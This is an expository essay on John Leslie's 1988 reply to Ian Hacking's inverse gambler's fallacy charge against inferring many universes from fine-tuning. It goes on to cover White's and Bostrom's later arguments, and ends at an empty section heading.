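# John Leslie's "No Inverse Gambler's Fallacy in Cosmology" and the dispute with Ian Hacking over many universes

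## Hacking's charge of 1987: one double six is no evidence of many rolls

"No Inverse Gambler's Fallacy in Cosmology" is a four-page paper by the philosopher John Leslie, published in the journal *Mind* in April 1988. It answers Ian Hacking's article *The Inverse Gambler's Fallacy* (1987), which had appeared in *Mind* the previous July (volume 96). Our universe permits life, and it seems it could very easily have failed to. A number of physicists and philosophers take this as a reason to think there are many other universes, most of them lifeless. Hacking thought that at least some of these people were reasoning like a gambler who sees a single double six and concludes that the dice have been rolling all evening. Leslie thought that the gambler's situation differs from ours in the one respect that matters. Thirty years later, Friederich (2018) still saw no consensus within reach (*Reconsidering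 the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*).

### Fine-tuning and many universes

Fine-tuning is the claim that life would have been impossible if certain physical constants or initial conditions had differed slightly. The word does not imply a tuner, as Leslie (1989) notes in *Universes*. The standard example is the speed at which the universe expanded just after the big bang. If it had been very slightly faster, matter would have thinned into a dilute hydrogen gas before any galaxies could form, and if it had been very slightly slower, everything would have fallen back together soon after the start. Leslie puts the margin at perhaps one part in 10^55. He adds that inflation, a short burst of accelerating expansion very early on, might remove the need for so exact a starting speed, although inflation itself seems to need delicate settings. Leslie grants that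 some of the claimed cases are no doubt mistaken. His dispute with Hacking is about what would follow if enough of them are right.

The multiverse hypothesis, M for short, is the hypothesis that very many universes exist, with constants that vary at random among them. What counts as one universe is a little vague; Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, settles for "a large, causally fairly disconnected spacetime region". Suppose that any one universe has a tiny chance p of getting constants that permit life. If there is only one universe, p is also the chance that life is possible anywhere. If there are N universes, and their constants are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them permits life is

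1 − (1 − p)^N,

which climbs towards certainty as N grows. Given enough universes, then, it is no surprise that some permit life. And living observers will of course find themselves in one of those, a point on which Leslie built his reply.

The main rival to M is design, and M appeals to people who grant that the universe looks made for life but do not want a maker. *Is Our Universe a Mere Fluke?* (van Brakel 1988) lays out the reasoning that Hacking criticized: a random jumble of forces and particles is extremely unlikely to fall into order on a single try, but there may have been indefinitely many tries, in which case chance would produce an order like ours somewhere or sometime, so chance is enough to explain it.

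This reasoning can do two different jobs. Someone who already believes in many universes can use it to stop being puzzled by fine-tuning. Someone who does not yet believe in them may want to treat fine-tuning as evidence that they exist, and that second use is the one in dispute here. Evidence E *confirms* a hypothesis M when it raises the probability of M, by however little. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of M once E is known:

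P(M|E) = P(M) × P(E|M) / P(E).

The denominator P(E) is a weighted average of the probability of E if M is true and the probability of E if M is false. So if M was neither certain nor ruled out to begin with, the fraction on the right is greater than 1, and E confirms M, exactly when E is more probable given M than given M's denial. This is a weak requirement, because evidence can meet it and still leave the hypothesis very improbable. Hacking objects that one form of the inference to many universes fails to meet even this requirement.

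### The gambler and the double six

In Hacking's story, a gambler walks into a room as someone is about to roll a pair of dice. An onlooker offers him a bet on whether this is the first roll of the night or there have been many already. The gambler slyly asks to see the result before he answers, and the onlooker agrees. The dice land double six. "Ha, that makes a difference," says the gambler, who now thinks there have been quite a few rolls.

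It makes no difference at all. Let D be the fact that this roll is a double six, and R the hypothesis that many rolls came before it. With fair dice, P(D|R) is 1/36. P(D|not-R) is also 1/36, because dice have no memory. The overall probability of D is therefore 1/36 as well, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(R|D) = P(R) × (1/36) / (1/36) = P(R).

If the gambler thought beforehand that there was an even chance the game had been going for hours, he should still think so after seeing the double six. He learns nothing about the game's length from that roll, just as he would have learned nothing from a three and a four.

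The calculation assumes that the rolls are independent, which Friederich takes to mean that their outcomes neither influence one another nor have a common cause. If they are not independent, the conclusion can change. For example, if the dice wore down with use so that sixes came up more often late in the evening, a double six would be some evidence of a long game. Nobody thinks casino dice behave this way, but it is harder to be sure that universes are independent of one another.

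In the ordinary gambler's fallacy, a player draws a conclusion about the next roll from known past rolls, whereas Hacking's gambler draws a conclusion about unknown past rolls from a known outcome. Goff, in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, describes a player who has rolled badly all night and reasons that a double six on the next roll must be a good bet, since a long series without one is unlikely. Both gamblers treat one roll as though it depended on the others.

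People do seem to reason in the way Hacking describes. In *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, Oppenheimer and Monin (2009) asked 108 Stanford undergraduates to imagine walking into a room and seeing a man flip a coin five times. Some read that all five flips came up heads, others that three were heads and two tails. They estimated on average that he had already flipped the coin 16.2 times before they came in if they read of the streak, and 8.7 times if they read of the mixed result. Another 80 students imagined passing a man rolling dice in a casino. The average estimate of his earlier rolls was 34.2 among those who read of three sixes on three dice, 10.6 for two sixes on two dice, and 3.2 for two sixes and a three on three dice. Two sixes and a three is half as probable as the pair of sixes (1/72 against 1/36), so these students were judging by how odd the roll looked, not how improbable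 it was.

Asking people to fill in a number might push them to invent a difference, so Oppenheimer and Monin gave 31 people at Princeton two rolls to consider, a triple six and a 2-4-5. Anyone who thought the roll irrelevant could write the same answer twice, and half of them did. The average answers still differed, at 20.4 for the triple six and 12.7 for the 2-4-5. (The paper describes this gap as more than threefold, but the ratio of the two means is about 1.6.) A last experiment used fifteen everyday stories, and people again tended to guess more earlier attempts when the outcome was rare. For example, they guessed 22.5 previous fishing trips for a man who lands a very large fish and 5.6 for one who catches only fish too small to keep. The stories are weaker evidence of a mistake than the dice, because anglers improve with practice and a big catch may well be a sign of a longer history.

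Throughout, the participants assumed there had been earlier trials and guessed only how many, which Oppenheimer and Monin call a weaker form of the fallacy. The fact that many people make a mistake about dice also does not settle whether cosmologists make it about universes, though one detail of the design is relevant to that question. Oppenheimer and Monin point out that if the man had meant to keep flipping until he got five heads, a streak would suggest a long sequence, so they left the moment of entry to chance.

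### The drowned swimmer

A similar inference to the gambler's is valid. Suppose a friend telephones from the casino and reports only that a double six came up at some point in the evening. The probability of this is 1/36, or about 3 per cent, if there was one roll, and about 94 per cent if there were a hundred. Someone who had thought the two numbers of rolls equally likely should now be about 97 per cent confident that there were a hundred.

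The gambler in the room also knows that a double six came up at some point in the evening, since that follows from what he saw. But he knows more specifically that *this* roll was a double six, which is no more likely if there were many rolls than if there was one. He goes wrong if he reasons only from the vaguer fact. Hacking's diagnosis is that a fact to be explained must be, in words that Bostrom quotes, "the most specific version of what is known".

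To show what happens otherwise, Hacking tells of John, an excellent swimmer who drowns in Lake Ontario. If he drowned there, he also drowned in either Lake Ontario or the Gulf of Mexico. If a hurricane was crossing the Gulf when he died, the best explanation of why he drowned in one of the two places is that the storm caught him, which is absurd because we know he drowned in Lake Ontario. A hurricane in the Gulf makes it more likely that a swimmer drowns in one of the two places, but it doesn't change the chance that he drowns in Lake Ontario.

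By Hacking's rule, "there is a universe fit for life" is too weak a report of what physics has discovered, because we know that this universe is fit for life. Nobody would make the same mistake about the swimmer, but it is more tempting in cosmology because the weaker report sounds fair. Other universes make it more probable that *some* universe is fit for life, but it is hard to see how they could affect the constants in this one. Roger White made this step precise when he restated the charge in 2000, and Bostrom attacked it in his answer.

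### Wheeler universes and Carter universes

Hacking directed his charge at only one kind of multiverse, proposed by the physicist John Wheeler. In it, the cosmos alternates for ever between big bang and big squeeze, and each bounce resets the constants at random. This produces a sequence of universes in time, which Hacking called Wheeler universes. He named Leslie and the physicist Paul Davies as having used such a sequence to explain fine-tuning. In the dice analogy, each cycle is a roll, ours came up double six, and Leslie and Davies supposedly infer that many rolls came before it.

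He contrasted this with a set of coexisting universes in which every possible configuration consistent with big-bang cosmology is realised. He called these Carter universes, after the physicist Brandon Carter. (Carter may not have believed in them. Leslie thinks that his phrase about "all conceivable combinations" of conditions and constants tempts readers to suppose he did, but that a charitable reader should resist this.) Hacking argues that the explanation succeeds in this case. All possible universes exist, and ours is a possible universe, so ours exists. We observe an orderly one because no other kind could support us. "Everything in this reasoning is deductive," he writes in a passage that Bostrom quotes, so it cannot contain a mistake about probability.

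Hardly anyone has accepted the exemption. In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom says that every author he knows of who has written about the exemption thinks Hacking is wrong about it. They disagree about which half of Hacking's position to give up.

An early critic, van Brakel, denied that there was any logical difference between the two models. He imagines a deity, Kwoth, who makes universes by drawing coloured monads from an urn. At first she draws them one at a time, which is slow. Then she gets a great many identical urns and draws with all of her very many hands at once, which does not change the statistics. The example refutes the idea that it matters whether the other universes come before ours or exist alongside it, but it does not fully answer Hacking's reason for exempting Carter's ensemble. Hacking describes that ensemble as containing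 every combination by stipulation, whereas Kwoth's random draws might all miss a given combination, however many hands she has.

Bostrom replies that the only relevant difference he can find is that the existence of a universe like ours follows deductively from Carter universes, but only with some probability from Wheeler universes. That probability can be as close to 1 as you like. With enough cycles, it is nearly certain that one of them permits life, and with infinitely many, each with the same non-zero chance, the probability is 1. It would be strange if an explanation failed completely at every probability below 1 and then worked perfectly at 1. Bostrom concludes that the inference is good in both cases.

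White also treats earlier and coexisting universes alike, but he draws the opposite conclusion. According to Goff, he extends the charge from Wheeler's theory to every form of multiverse. If earlier universes cannot affect the values of the constants in ours, neither can coexisting ones. A gambler who infers from his double six that there are many other tables in the casino therefore makes the same mistake as one who infers that there were many earlier rolls.

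The critics seem to be right about the exemption, because Hacking's own rule about specific facts gives no reason to accept Carter's ensemble while rejecting Wheeler's sequence. If the fact to be explained is that a universe with constants like ours exists, both hypotheses gain support, since Carter's ensemble makes that fact certain and a long Wheeler sequence makes it very probable. If the fact is instead that this particular universe came out fit for life, neither gains support. Extra cycles are irrelevant to that fact, and so is the guarantee that every configuration turns up somewhere, because the guarantee does not determine which configuration this universe has.

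Hacking might reply that "all possible universes" includes this very one, so Carter's ensemble guarantees that it exists, not just that something like it does. But then a longer Wheeler sequence might also make this very universe more likely to occur. Whether a longer sequence does this became one of the main questions in the later debate. Bostrom thinks the Wheeler inference looked bad only because Hacking illustrated it with a story in which the gambler would have seen the roll however it landed.

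## Leslie's reply of 1988: nobody could have seen a universe unfit for life

If the dice in Hacking's story had shown a three and a four, the gambler would still have been there to see them. But if our universe's constants had been wrong for life, nobody would have been here to find out. The argument for many universes relies on this fact, which Hacking's story leaves out, so Leslie concludes that the story "would seem to be irrelevant".

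Hacking's gambling analogy lacks an observation selection effect, a feature of how we get our evidence that lets us observe only some outcomes. Leslie explains this effect with a fishing apparatus that accepts only fish 23.2576 inches long, give or take one part in a million. You lower it into a cloudy lake and bring up a fish. It would be very odd if the lake's only fish happened to have that length. If the lake holds millions of fish of different lengths, the catch is no mystery, since one of them was likely to fit and the apparatus would have rejected the rest. Leslie insists that this explanation requires real fish of other lengths, not merely possible ones, and that the same is true of universes.

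The same issue of *Mind* carried two more replies to Hacking, P. J. McGrath's *The inverse gambler's fallacy and cosmology* (1988) and one by Whitaker. Bostrom writes in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* that Leslie, McGrath and Whitaker independently noticed that Hacking's example contains no selection effect. Leslie restated his reply in chapter 6 of *Universes*, which draws on the *Mind* article. His stories below come from the book.

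### The gambler kept outside

Leslie points out that Hacking's gambler does not have to wait outside the room until someone rolls a double six. Bostrom later worked with a version in which he does have to wait, which changes the answer. Suppose the gambler thinks it equally likely that the roller has planned one roll or a hundred. If he walks in at random and sees a double six, he should still think so. Now suppose a doorman lets him in only if a double six comes up. His chance of getting in is 1/36 if the roller planned one roll, and 1 − (35/36)^100, or about 0.94, if the roller planned a hundred. Once inside, he should therefore be about 97 per cent confident that the roller planned a hundred, as should someone who hears by telephone that a double six came up at some point in the evening.

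His figure takes account of everything he knows. He can see that this particular roll is a double six, but he would have seen a double six whichever roll let him in. That detail therefore favours neither plan, and his evidence is just that he got in.

What the gambler can infer depends on the rule for letting him in. Leslie, who had already argued with Hacking about how to apply Bayes' theorem here, compares two policies. Under the first, the roller makes a thousand rolls and invites the gambler in only if the thousandth is a double six. The gambler's chance of getting in is then 1/36, the same as with a single roll, so he can't infer anything about the number of rolls from being invited in. Under the second, the roller invites him in as soon as a double six appears, and gives up after a thousand failures. The gambler is then almost sure to get in, since the chance of a thousand failures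 in a row is less than one in a trillion.

Yet under both policies the gambler can see only a double six. A selection effect is therefore not enough to justify the inference. The extra rolls must also give the gambler extra chances of getting in. White later called this requirement the converse selection effect and used it to attack the inference, although Leslie's comparison already contains it as part of his defence.

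McGrath's two stories resemble the policy of stopping at the first double six. In both, Jane is asleep, and a double six will wake her. The rolls happen one after another in one story and simultaneously in the other. Either way, each additional roll is another chance for Jane to wake, so her waking is evidence of many rolls. The timing makes no difference, which is another reason to doubt that Hacking could treat successive and coexisting universes differently.

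McGrath went too far in saying that Jane should infer 25 rolls, the smallest number that makes at least one double six more likely than not (the chance is about 0.506). White objected that this holds only if Jane was almost certain to wake. If the roller had resolved to continue until she woke, the probability of needing at least 25 rolls is (35/36)^24, or about 0.51, so she can conclude that there were probably at least that many. But if she knew that the roller would stop after ten, she could not conclude from waking that there had been 25. Or suppose she had thought there was one chance in a thousand of a hundred rolls, and that otherwise there would be just one. Waking would greatly raise the probability of a hundred rolls, but only to about 3 per cent, so a single roll would still be much more likely.

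### The gambler created by a double six

Unlike Jane and the waiting gambler, who exist before anyone rolls the dice, we did not exist before our universe did. Leslie raises the worry that the argument treats us as disembodied spirits waiting for a universe with bodies in it. In his revised story, someone is going to roll two dice, either once or a thousand times. Whenever they show a double six, a gambler comes into existence in the room and vanishes before the next roll. You are one of these gamblers, and the question is whether you have any reason to think that the plan was for a thousand rolls.

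Leslie thinks you do. With a thousand rolls, some gambler would very likely be looking at a double six, as you are, whereas with one roll there would very likely be no gambler at all. Other information could outweigh this. If you knew that the roller hated gamblers, for example, you might think it much more likely that he planned to roll only once. It also doesn't follow that you are more likely to have come from a ninety-third roll than from a first, because every roll had the same chance of being a double six.

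In a variant that is harder for Leslie, every roll creates a gambler, but a gambler becomes conscious only if his or her own roll is a double six. If you find yourself conscious, you may naturally ask how other people's rolls could have improved your chances, and Leslie admits that here one feels "tugged strongly in Hacking's direction". Your chance of becoming conscious was 1/36 however many rolls there were, just as it was when only the thousandth roll counted.

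Leslie does not dispute this, and says that he and Davies would never argue that other universes made *this* universe more likely to permit life. But he thinks the inference still holds, and he uses another fishing story to explain why. A mad scientist numbers millions of fertilised, frozen human ova. For each in turn she fishes for ten seconds with the apparatus that accepts only 23.2576-inch fish, and if she catches nothing she destroys the ovum. A boy who grows from one of these ova has been extremely lucky. Leslie says the boy can still believe the scientist's account, about as readily as if she had said she fished for his ovum over and over until she succeeded. But he should refuse to believe that there was only one ovum and one ten-second attempt.

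This comparison is open to question. Fishing repeatedly for this boy's ovum would make his birth more likely, but fishing for millions of other ova would only make it more likely that some baby was born. To treat the two cases alike, Leslie needs a reason for the boy to argue from the fact that somebody was born, which Hacking's rule about specific facts forbids. Alternatively, he needs a reason to think that a freezer holding millions of ova was more likely to contain the boy's. Later defenders of the argument have tried both.

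### Less amazing, though no less lucky

Leslie's own answer is that other universes leave us as lucky as ever but make our luck less amazing. In his illustration, Mr Jones wins a lottery with a thousand million tickets. Winning three lotteries in a row, each with a thousand tickets, would have been equally improbable, since (1/1000)^3 is one in a thousand million. But it would have been much more amazing, and we would suspect him of cheating. If most of the tickets in the big lottery were sold, somebody was likely to win it. By contrast, if the same thousand people each bought one ticket in each of the three small lotteries, the chance that any of them would win all three was one in a million.

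Leslie uses a story about typing monkeys to show that many universes reduce amazement only if there is also a selection effect. Someone shows Mr Henry a sonnet and tells him that a monkey typed it by chance. Hearing that vast numbers of other men are looking at other monkeys' work in other rooms should not make him less astonished, because he could easily have been looking at gibberish. Mr Thomas is told that each man would have been shot unless his own monkey produced a sonnet. Leslie thinks Mr Thomas can stop being puzzled, because with enough monkeys some men were likely to survive, and every survivor would be looking at a sonnet.

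Still, the other monkeys did no more to help Mr Thomas's monkey than they did to help Mr Henry's. Mr Thomas may be right to feel less amazed, but it is a further step to say that he has gained evidence that the other monkeys exist. Leslie takes that step by way of a general claim about explanation, that "a fairly reliable sign of correctness is ability to reduce amazement". (White cites Leslie's words about reducing amazement as "1988, p. 112". They cannot come from the *Mind* article, which runs from page 269 to page 272, but they do appear on page 141 of *Universes*.)

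This claim has some merit. Suppose that Smith deals himself thirteen spades at bridge and wins a million dollars. Any other particular hand was just as improbable, but this one makes us suspicious because we can see a tidy explanation for it. Leslie connects this with Bayes' theorem, since thirteen spades are far more likely if Smith cheated than if he dealt honestly. The hand is amazing if the deal was honest, and it confirms the hypothesis of cheating, which removes the amazement. Leslie does not claim that confirmation and reduced amazement always go together. He mentions David Lewis's point that if a pack of cards really had fallen into perfect order after one shuffle, learning the correct explanation would only make us more amazed.

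White objects that amazement can also diminish without any confirmation. Leslie tells of an archer who shoots an arrow at random into a forest and hits Mr Brown. He takes this as persuasive evidence that the forest is full of people, even though the others' presence made Mr Brown no more likely to be hit. White tells a similar story from the victim's side. You would be astonished if a stray shot hit you when you were alone in a forest, but in a crowd you would think yourself unlucky, since the shot was likely to hit somebody.

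White then replaces the bullet with a paintball and asks how you should bet. A paintball fired at random has hit you, and you do not know whether you are alone or in a crowd. A crowd would make the hit less surprising, but it would not make the paintball more likely to hit you. If the chance is one in a thousand either way, and you play two hundred thousand times, half of them alone and half in a crowd, you can expect about a hundred hits in each case. If you bet on the crowd at even odds after every hit, you will break even on average, so the hit does not confirm the crowd hypothesis.

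The archer has different evidence, because he learns whether his arrow hit anyone. A random arrow is much more likely to hit someone in a full forest than in an almost empty one, so learning that it did supports the hypothesis of a crowd, just as learning that some universe permits life supports the hypothesis of many universes. The victim knows something more specific, and the bet is even for him because he would have been in the forest whether or not anyone else was. If he was much more likely to be there as one of a crowd, then finding himself there, hit by a paintball, would favour the crowd. White's bet refutes the general claim that whatever reduces amazement is thereby confirmed, but it does not settle which of these positions we are in with respect to our universe.

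### Many universes or design

Leslie's story of the firing squad raises the same difficulty. Fifty sharpshooters fire at a condemned man and all of them miss. It would be a poor response to remark that if they had hit him he would not be there to think about it. Leslie says the man should conclude that the sharpshooters are fond of him, unless perhaps immense numbers of firing squads are at work and he is one of the very rare survivors.

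White's reasoning about the paintball counts against inferring many squads but not against inferring friendly sharpshooters. If each of the fifty men had, say, a one in ten chance of missing by accident, the chance that all of them would miss was one in 10^50, however many other squads there were. If they meant to miss, the prisoner was practically certain to survive. Leslie comes close to this point when he grants that a survivor might think friendliness the more likely cause of his own escape, even if he were convinced that there were many squads and that a few prisoners would survive by chance. In cosmology, this would be a reason to prefer design. Leslie suspects that it is not a particularly good one, but says that perhaps we should bear it in mind.

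In *The Prerequisites of Life in Our Universe*, from the same year as the *Mind* article, Leslie (1988) presented many universes and design as alternative interpretations of fine-tuning. He never meant to defend many universes against design. On the design interpretation, there is a single universe, and a Mind or "a more abstract Creative Principle" selected its properties to make life possible. Leslie thought one could reasonably call either "God". He preferred the abstract version, in which the ethical need for a good universe is itself responsible for its existence.

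In *Universes*, Leslie says that any support his stories give to God, they give equally to many universes. He compares fine-tuning to an empty treasure chest on an island inhabited only by Bob, who owns the chest, and two other men, Mike and Jim. The empty chest is fairly strong evidence that Mike is a thief and equally strong evidence that Jim is. They may also have robbed Bob together, and Leslie likewise thinks that God may have created many universes.

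## White's restatement of 2000 and Bostrom's answer

Leslie held that fine-tuning supports many universes as much as it supports God. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, argued that fine-tuning may support a designer but does not support many universes. Phil Dowe had made a similar but less detailed case in 1998. White restated Hacking's rule about specific facts as a claim about probabilities.

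### This universe or some universe

Suppose a big bang can produce any one of n equally likely configurations, only one of which permits life. White names our universe α, or Alpha. The name refers to the same universe in every possible scenario, so it makes sense to say that Alpha might have had different constants and contained no life. Let E be the proposition that Alpha permits life, and E' the weaker proposition that some universe does.

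E' becomes more probable as the number of independent universes grows, but P(E) stays at 1/n because the other universes don't influence Alpha's constants. Since M raises the probability of E' but not of E, Bayes' theorem implies that only E' confirms M.

An example with at most two universes shows the difference between learning E and learning E'. Let n be 36, as with the dice, and suppose that one universe (Alpha) and two universes (Alpha and Beta) are equally likely at the start. M is then the hypothesis that there are two. The probability of E' is 36/1296 if there is one universe, and 1 − (35/36)^2 = 71/1296 if there are two. Learning E' therefore raises the probability of M from 1/2 to 71/(71 + 36), or about 0.66. Learning E leaves it at 1/2, because E has a probability of 1/36 whether there is one universe or two.

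We know both E and E', and they give different answers. White uses E because of the total evidence requirement, the rule that we must judge a hypothesis on everything we know, not just on a weaker fact that follows from what we know. Suppose you feel sick, and somebody suggests that Adam got drunk last night. His drinking would not make you more likely to feel sick, but it would make it more likely that someone in the room does. If you knew only that someone in the room felt sick, you would have some evidence that Adam got drunk, but you have none once you know that the sick person is you.

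Bostrom answered White in the second chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the total evidence requirement is mistaken. He imagines a demographer who reads that three named film stars died in one week and uses the number to estimate the death rate among film stars. The reviewer says the requirement would forbid this estimate, because the rate is independent of whether those three people in particular died. But the two are not independent, since a higher death rate among stars makes each star, including these three, more likely to die in a given week. The named deaths are therefore still evidence of a higher rate. White argues that the number of universes, by contrast, does not affect how likely Alpha was to have the constants it has.

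### Jane and the other sleepers

White replies to Leslie that there is a selection effect, but that it is not enough to support the inference to many universes. He adapts McGrath's story of Jane, who wakes if any roll is a double six. In White's version, Jane is one of an unknown number of sleepers, each with a partner who rolls a pair of dice. A sleeper wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. Jane wakes and concludes that there are probably many other sleepers.

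Jane could not have observed any outcome except a double six, so the selection effect is as strong as Leslie's argument requires. But her chance of observing a double six was 1/36 however many others there were, so she has learned nothing about their number. The same is true of Leslie's gambler who becomes conscious only if his own roll is a double six.

The inference to many universes therefore needs what White calls a converse selection effect. Any universe we observe must permit life, but the inference also requires that if some universe permits life, whichever it is, we are more likely to exist and observe it. This would be true if we had been "disembodied spirits waiting for a big bang" to give us somewhere to live. White thinks that we are products of the big bang that produced Alpha, and that if Alpha had been barren, life in another universe would not have been us. Others, including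 Darren Bradley, have pointed out that even without spirits, the matter we are made of might have turned up in a different universe. Leslie had already conceded that other universes do not make this one more likely to permit life, and if White is right, that concession is enough to defeat the inference.

White also explains why many universes might make our luck less surprising without gaining any support from it. If there is only one universe, a designer who wants life has to put it there, so design makes it much more probable that Alpha permits life. Fine-tuning is then surprising because it makes us doubt that the big bang was an accident. If there are very many universes, a designer who wants life somewhere has little reason to choose Alpha, assuming that life in a few places would be enough. Design then hardly raises the probability that Alpha permits life. Knowing that there were many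 universes would therefore remove our reason to suspect design, and so we would no longer be surprised. But we would first need other evidence for the many universes.

In a postscript added when the collection *God and Design* reprinted *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes*, White (2003) regrets having rested his argument on the contrast between E and E'. An objector had pointed out that even if we had learned only that some universe has life, we could have called that universe β and reported that β permits life. White now relies on an "observation principle", by which something I observe is evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it more likely that I would observe it. If I roll a double six in my office, I have no evidence that my colleagues are rolling dice in theirs, whatever I call the roll and even if someone would have shot me before I could see any other result.

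### Are universes independent?

In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom holds that E, and not only E', confirms M. He rejects White's claim that E is equally probable whether or not there are many universes. The reviewer misread him as conceding that many universes do not make E more probable, and so found him inconsistent when he later insists on using all the evidence.

White's claim assumes that universes arise independently, like rolls of a die, and Bostrom says there is no empirical reason to believe this. In Lee Smolin's speculative theory, black holes give birth to new universes, which inherit some of their parent's properties. In some versions of Wheeler's oscillating model, properties also pass from one cycle to the next. Even universes that do not affect one another may have a common cause. According to inflation theory, universes form as bubbles in a shared background space, so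 the constants in one bubble may carry information about that space and therefore about the other bubbles. Bostrom thinks that most proposed multiverse models contradict White's assumption.

A common cause does not by itself give White's opponents evidence of many universes. Suppose that every roll tonight uses the same dice, which may be loaded. A double six is then evidence that the dice are loaded, and that any other rolls also came up double six. It is evidence of many rolls only if loaded dice tend to be used in long games. Boyce explains in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection* that Smolin's theory has a link of this kind. Constants that permit life overlap with those that produce many black holes, so a universe with life is more likely to have many related universes.

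Boyce sets such theories aside, on the grounds that any support they get from fine-tuning does not come just from random variation and a selection effect. Saward (2013), in *Fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse*, is less favourable to White, concluding that White's reasoning is correct, if at all, only for a limited set of multiverses. The two points are compatible, since White's argument applies only to universes whose constants vary independently and at random, but those are the universes Hacking and Leslie were arguing about.

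Bostrom's next objection applies even there. Two events can be physically independent even though learning about one should change what we believe about the other. He imagines three equally probable worlds, each with one big universe and one small one that do not influence each other. The big universe is a in the first world, b in the second and c in the third. The small one is d in the first world and e in the other two. If you learn that you are in e, you can rule out the first world, so the probability that the big universe is b or c rises from 2/3 to 1.

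The example shows that physical independence does not by itself settle what we should believe. But in the example you gain information by learning that e exists, since e exists in only two of the three worlds. White's calculation takes Alpha's existence as given and concerns only its configuration.

Bostrom also argues that White cannot consistently allow even E' to support M. If one universe gives no information about any other, he reasons, then learning that some universe permits life should not be evidence that there are more. But E' can support M even if no universe affects another. In the same way, a telephone report that a double six came up during an evening of dice supports the hypothesis that there were many rolls, although no roll affects another.

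### Testing the symmetry argument

Bostrom's other objection is to what White's view implies about universes other than ours. According to White, learning E' raises the probability of M, and then learning that Alpha permits life brings it back down. It follows that learning instead that one of the other universes permits life would raise the probability of M further, since the probability of M given E' is an average over the ways in which E' could be true. Bostrom finds this incredible. Once we know that some universe permits life, he sees no reason why its being Alpha should count against many universes while its being another would count in their favour. He says that our living in Alpha cannot make it special, because our living here presupposes that it permits life.

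The example with two universes contains exactly the asymmetry he describes, and there is nothing wrong with it. Given E', there is a 72/107 chance that Alpha permits life, in which case M has a probability of 1/2. There is a 35/107 chance that only Beta does, in which case M is certain, because Beta exists only if there are two universes. The average is

(72/107) × (1/2) + (35/107) × 1 = 71/107,

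as it should be. Learning that Beta permits life would prove M simply because it would prove that Beta exists. Alpha is special in White's model because it exists whether or not M is true.

Bostrom can still ask why we should accept that model. If God or chance had produced only one universe, it might have been Beta. Suppose a single universe would have been equally likely to be Alpha or Beta. Then the probability that Alpha exists and permits life is 1/72 if there is one universe and 1/36 if there are two, so learning this raises the probability of M from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning the same about Beta would also raise it to 2/3, which restores the symmetry between them.

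The dispute therefore depends on whether we may take Alpha's existence as given. Draper, Draper and Pust (2007), whom Boyce quotes, point out that White takes it as given, presumably because he is asking what fine-tuning shows rather than what the mere existence of our universe shows. In the symmetrical version, for example, Alpha is certain to exist if there are two universes and has an even chance if there is one, so its existence alone raises the probability of M to 2/3. Learning that Alpha also permits life then leaves that probability unchanged.

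### A universe of chaotic light

Bostrom sees this difficulty. Suppose Alpha had contained only chaotic light. If fine-tuning supported M only because many universes make Alpha more likely to exist, then an Alpha full of chaotic light would support M equally well. He thinks it would not, so his account has to give life some role.

White makes a similar complaint in the postscript. Design favours some outcomes of a big bang over others, but more universes make every outcome more likely to occur somewhere. So if our universe were evidence for others, any universe would have been, which White thinks cannot be right. He applies this to the idea that each of us was drawn from a pool of possible people, so that more universes with life gave us more chances of existing. Fine-tuning is irrelevant to that reasoning, he argues, because it would work just as well if every universe were bound to produce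 life. White also claims that fine-tuning would weaken the case, because extra universes would then add fewer people. This seems mistaken. If my chance of existing is proportional to the expected number of people, doubling the universes doubles that chance whether life is common or rare, and the support for M depends on that ratio.

One might try to give life a role by saying, as Leslie does, that life is surprising and chaotic light is not. Peter van Inwagen compares us to someone who must draw the shortest of 1,048,576 straws or be killed before he can see what he has drawn. If he finds himself alive, he should suspect that someone rigged the draw, even though he was just as unlikely to draw any other straw. Paul Horwich's analysis of surprise fits such cases. He calls a fact surprising when it is very improbable on our assumptions, it makes those assumptions much less probable, and some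 alternative that was not too implausible at the outset would make it nearly certain. But to use this analysis to support many universes, we would first have to show that many universes make life in Alpha nearly certain and do not do the same for chaotic light. Bostrom points out that if we could show this, Bayes' theorem would give us the conclusion directly, without any mention of surprise.

### The angel and the messenger

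Bostrom's own account starts from how we get our evidence. In his thought experiment, you are an angel, and nothing physical exists yet. God goes away for a week to create either one universe or many, which you think equally likely. A messenger then tells you that Alpha exists. Your conclusion should depend on how the messenger came to report on Alpha.

If he visited some universe or other and it happened to be Alpha, you learn nothing about how many universes there are, because he was bound to come back with news of some universe. If instead he picked Alpha at random from all the possible universes and set out to discover whether it exists, finding it would be good evidence that God created many. Bostrom thinks our situation is unlike this second case, because we did not choose a possible universe and then discover that it was real.

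The first story is closer, but it lets the messenger report on lifeless universes, which nobody could do from inside them. So in the third story he looks for a universe with observers, and finds Alpha. If God had ensured that at least one such universe would exist, the messenger was again bound to succeed, and you learn nothing. But if each universe had only a small chance of containing observers, the existence of many universes would make his success more likely, so his report supports M.

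Hearing that the universe the messenger found is Alpha should make no further difference. Suppose that God made one or two universes, drawn at random from a large stock, and that each had a 1/36 chance of life. With two universes, Alpha is twice as likely to be among them, but there is a small chance that the other one also has life and the messenger reports on it instead. With both effects included, the report about Alpha raises the probability of M to 71/107, just as E' did.

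The second effect matters when there are many universes with life. At these odds, a thousand universes and a million are both practically certain to include life. Alpha was a thousand times more likely to be among the million, but the messenger would also have had about a thousand times as many universes to choose from, so his report does not favour the million. Bostrom refines the story again by having the messenger pick a random observer, which favours universes with large populations. He later develops this into the rule that we should reason as if we were random members of some suitable class of observers.

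A universe of chaotic light does not play this part. A messenger looking for observers would never report on one. A messenger willing to report on anything might, but the chance that the universe he visited contained that particular light does not depend on how many universes there are. The light would be evidence for M only if he had been looking for it. In our case, a report is possible only if there is life, so life plays the part that Bostrom wanted.

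White can reply that the messenger example reintroduces the converse selection effect. If Beta had been the only universe with life, the messenger would have reported on Beta, but we would not have been there. The same difference arises in the sleepers example. Suppose a visitor looks for anyone who is awake and finds Jane. If he had thought it equally likely that there was one sleeper or a hundred, he should now be about 97 per cent confident that there were a hundred. Bostrom's model seems to require Jane to reason as the visitor does, whereas White thinks she should still regard the two numbers as equally likely.

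## The debate since 2002: does the number of universes affect whether ours exists?

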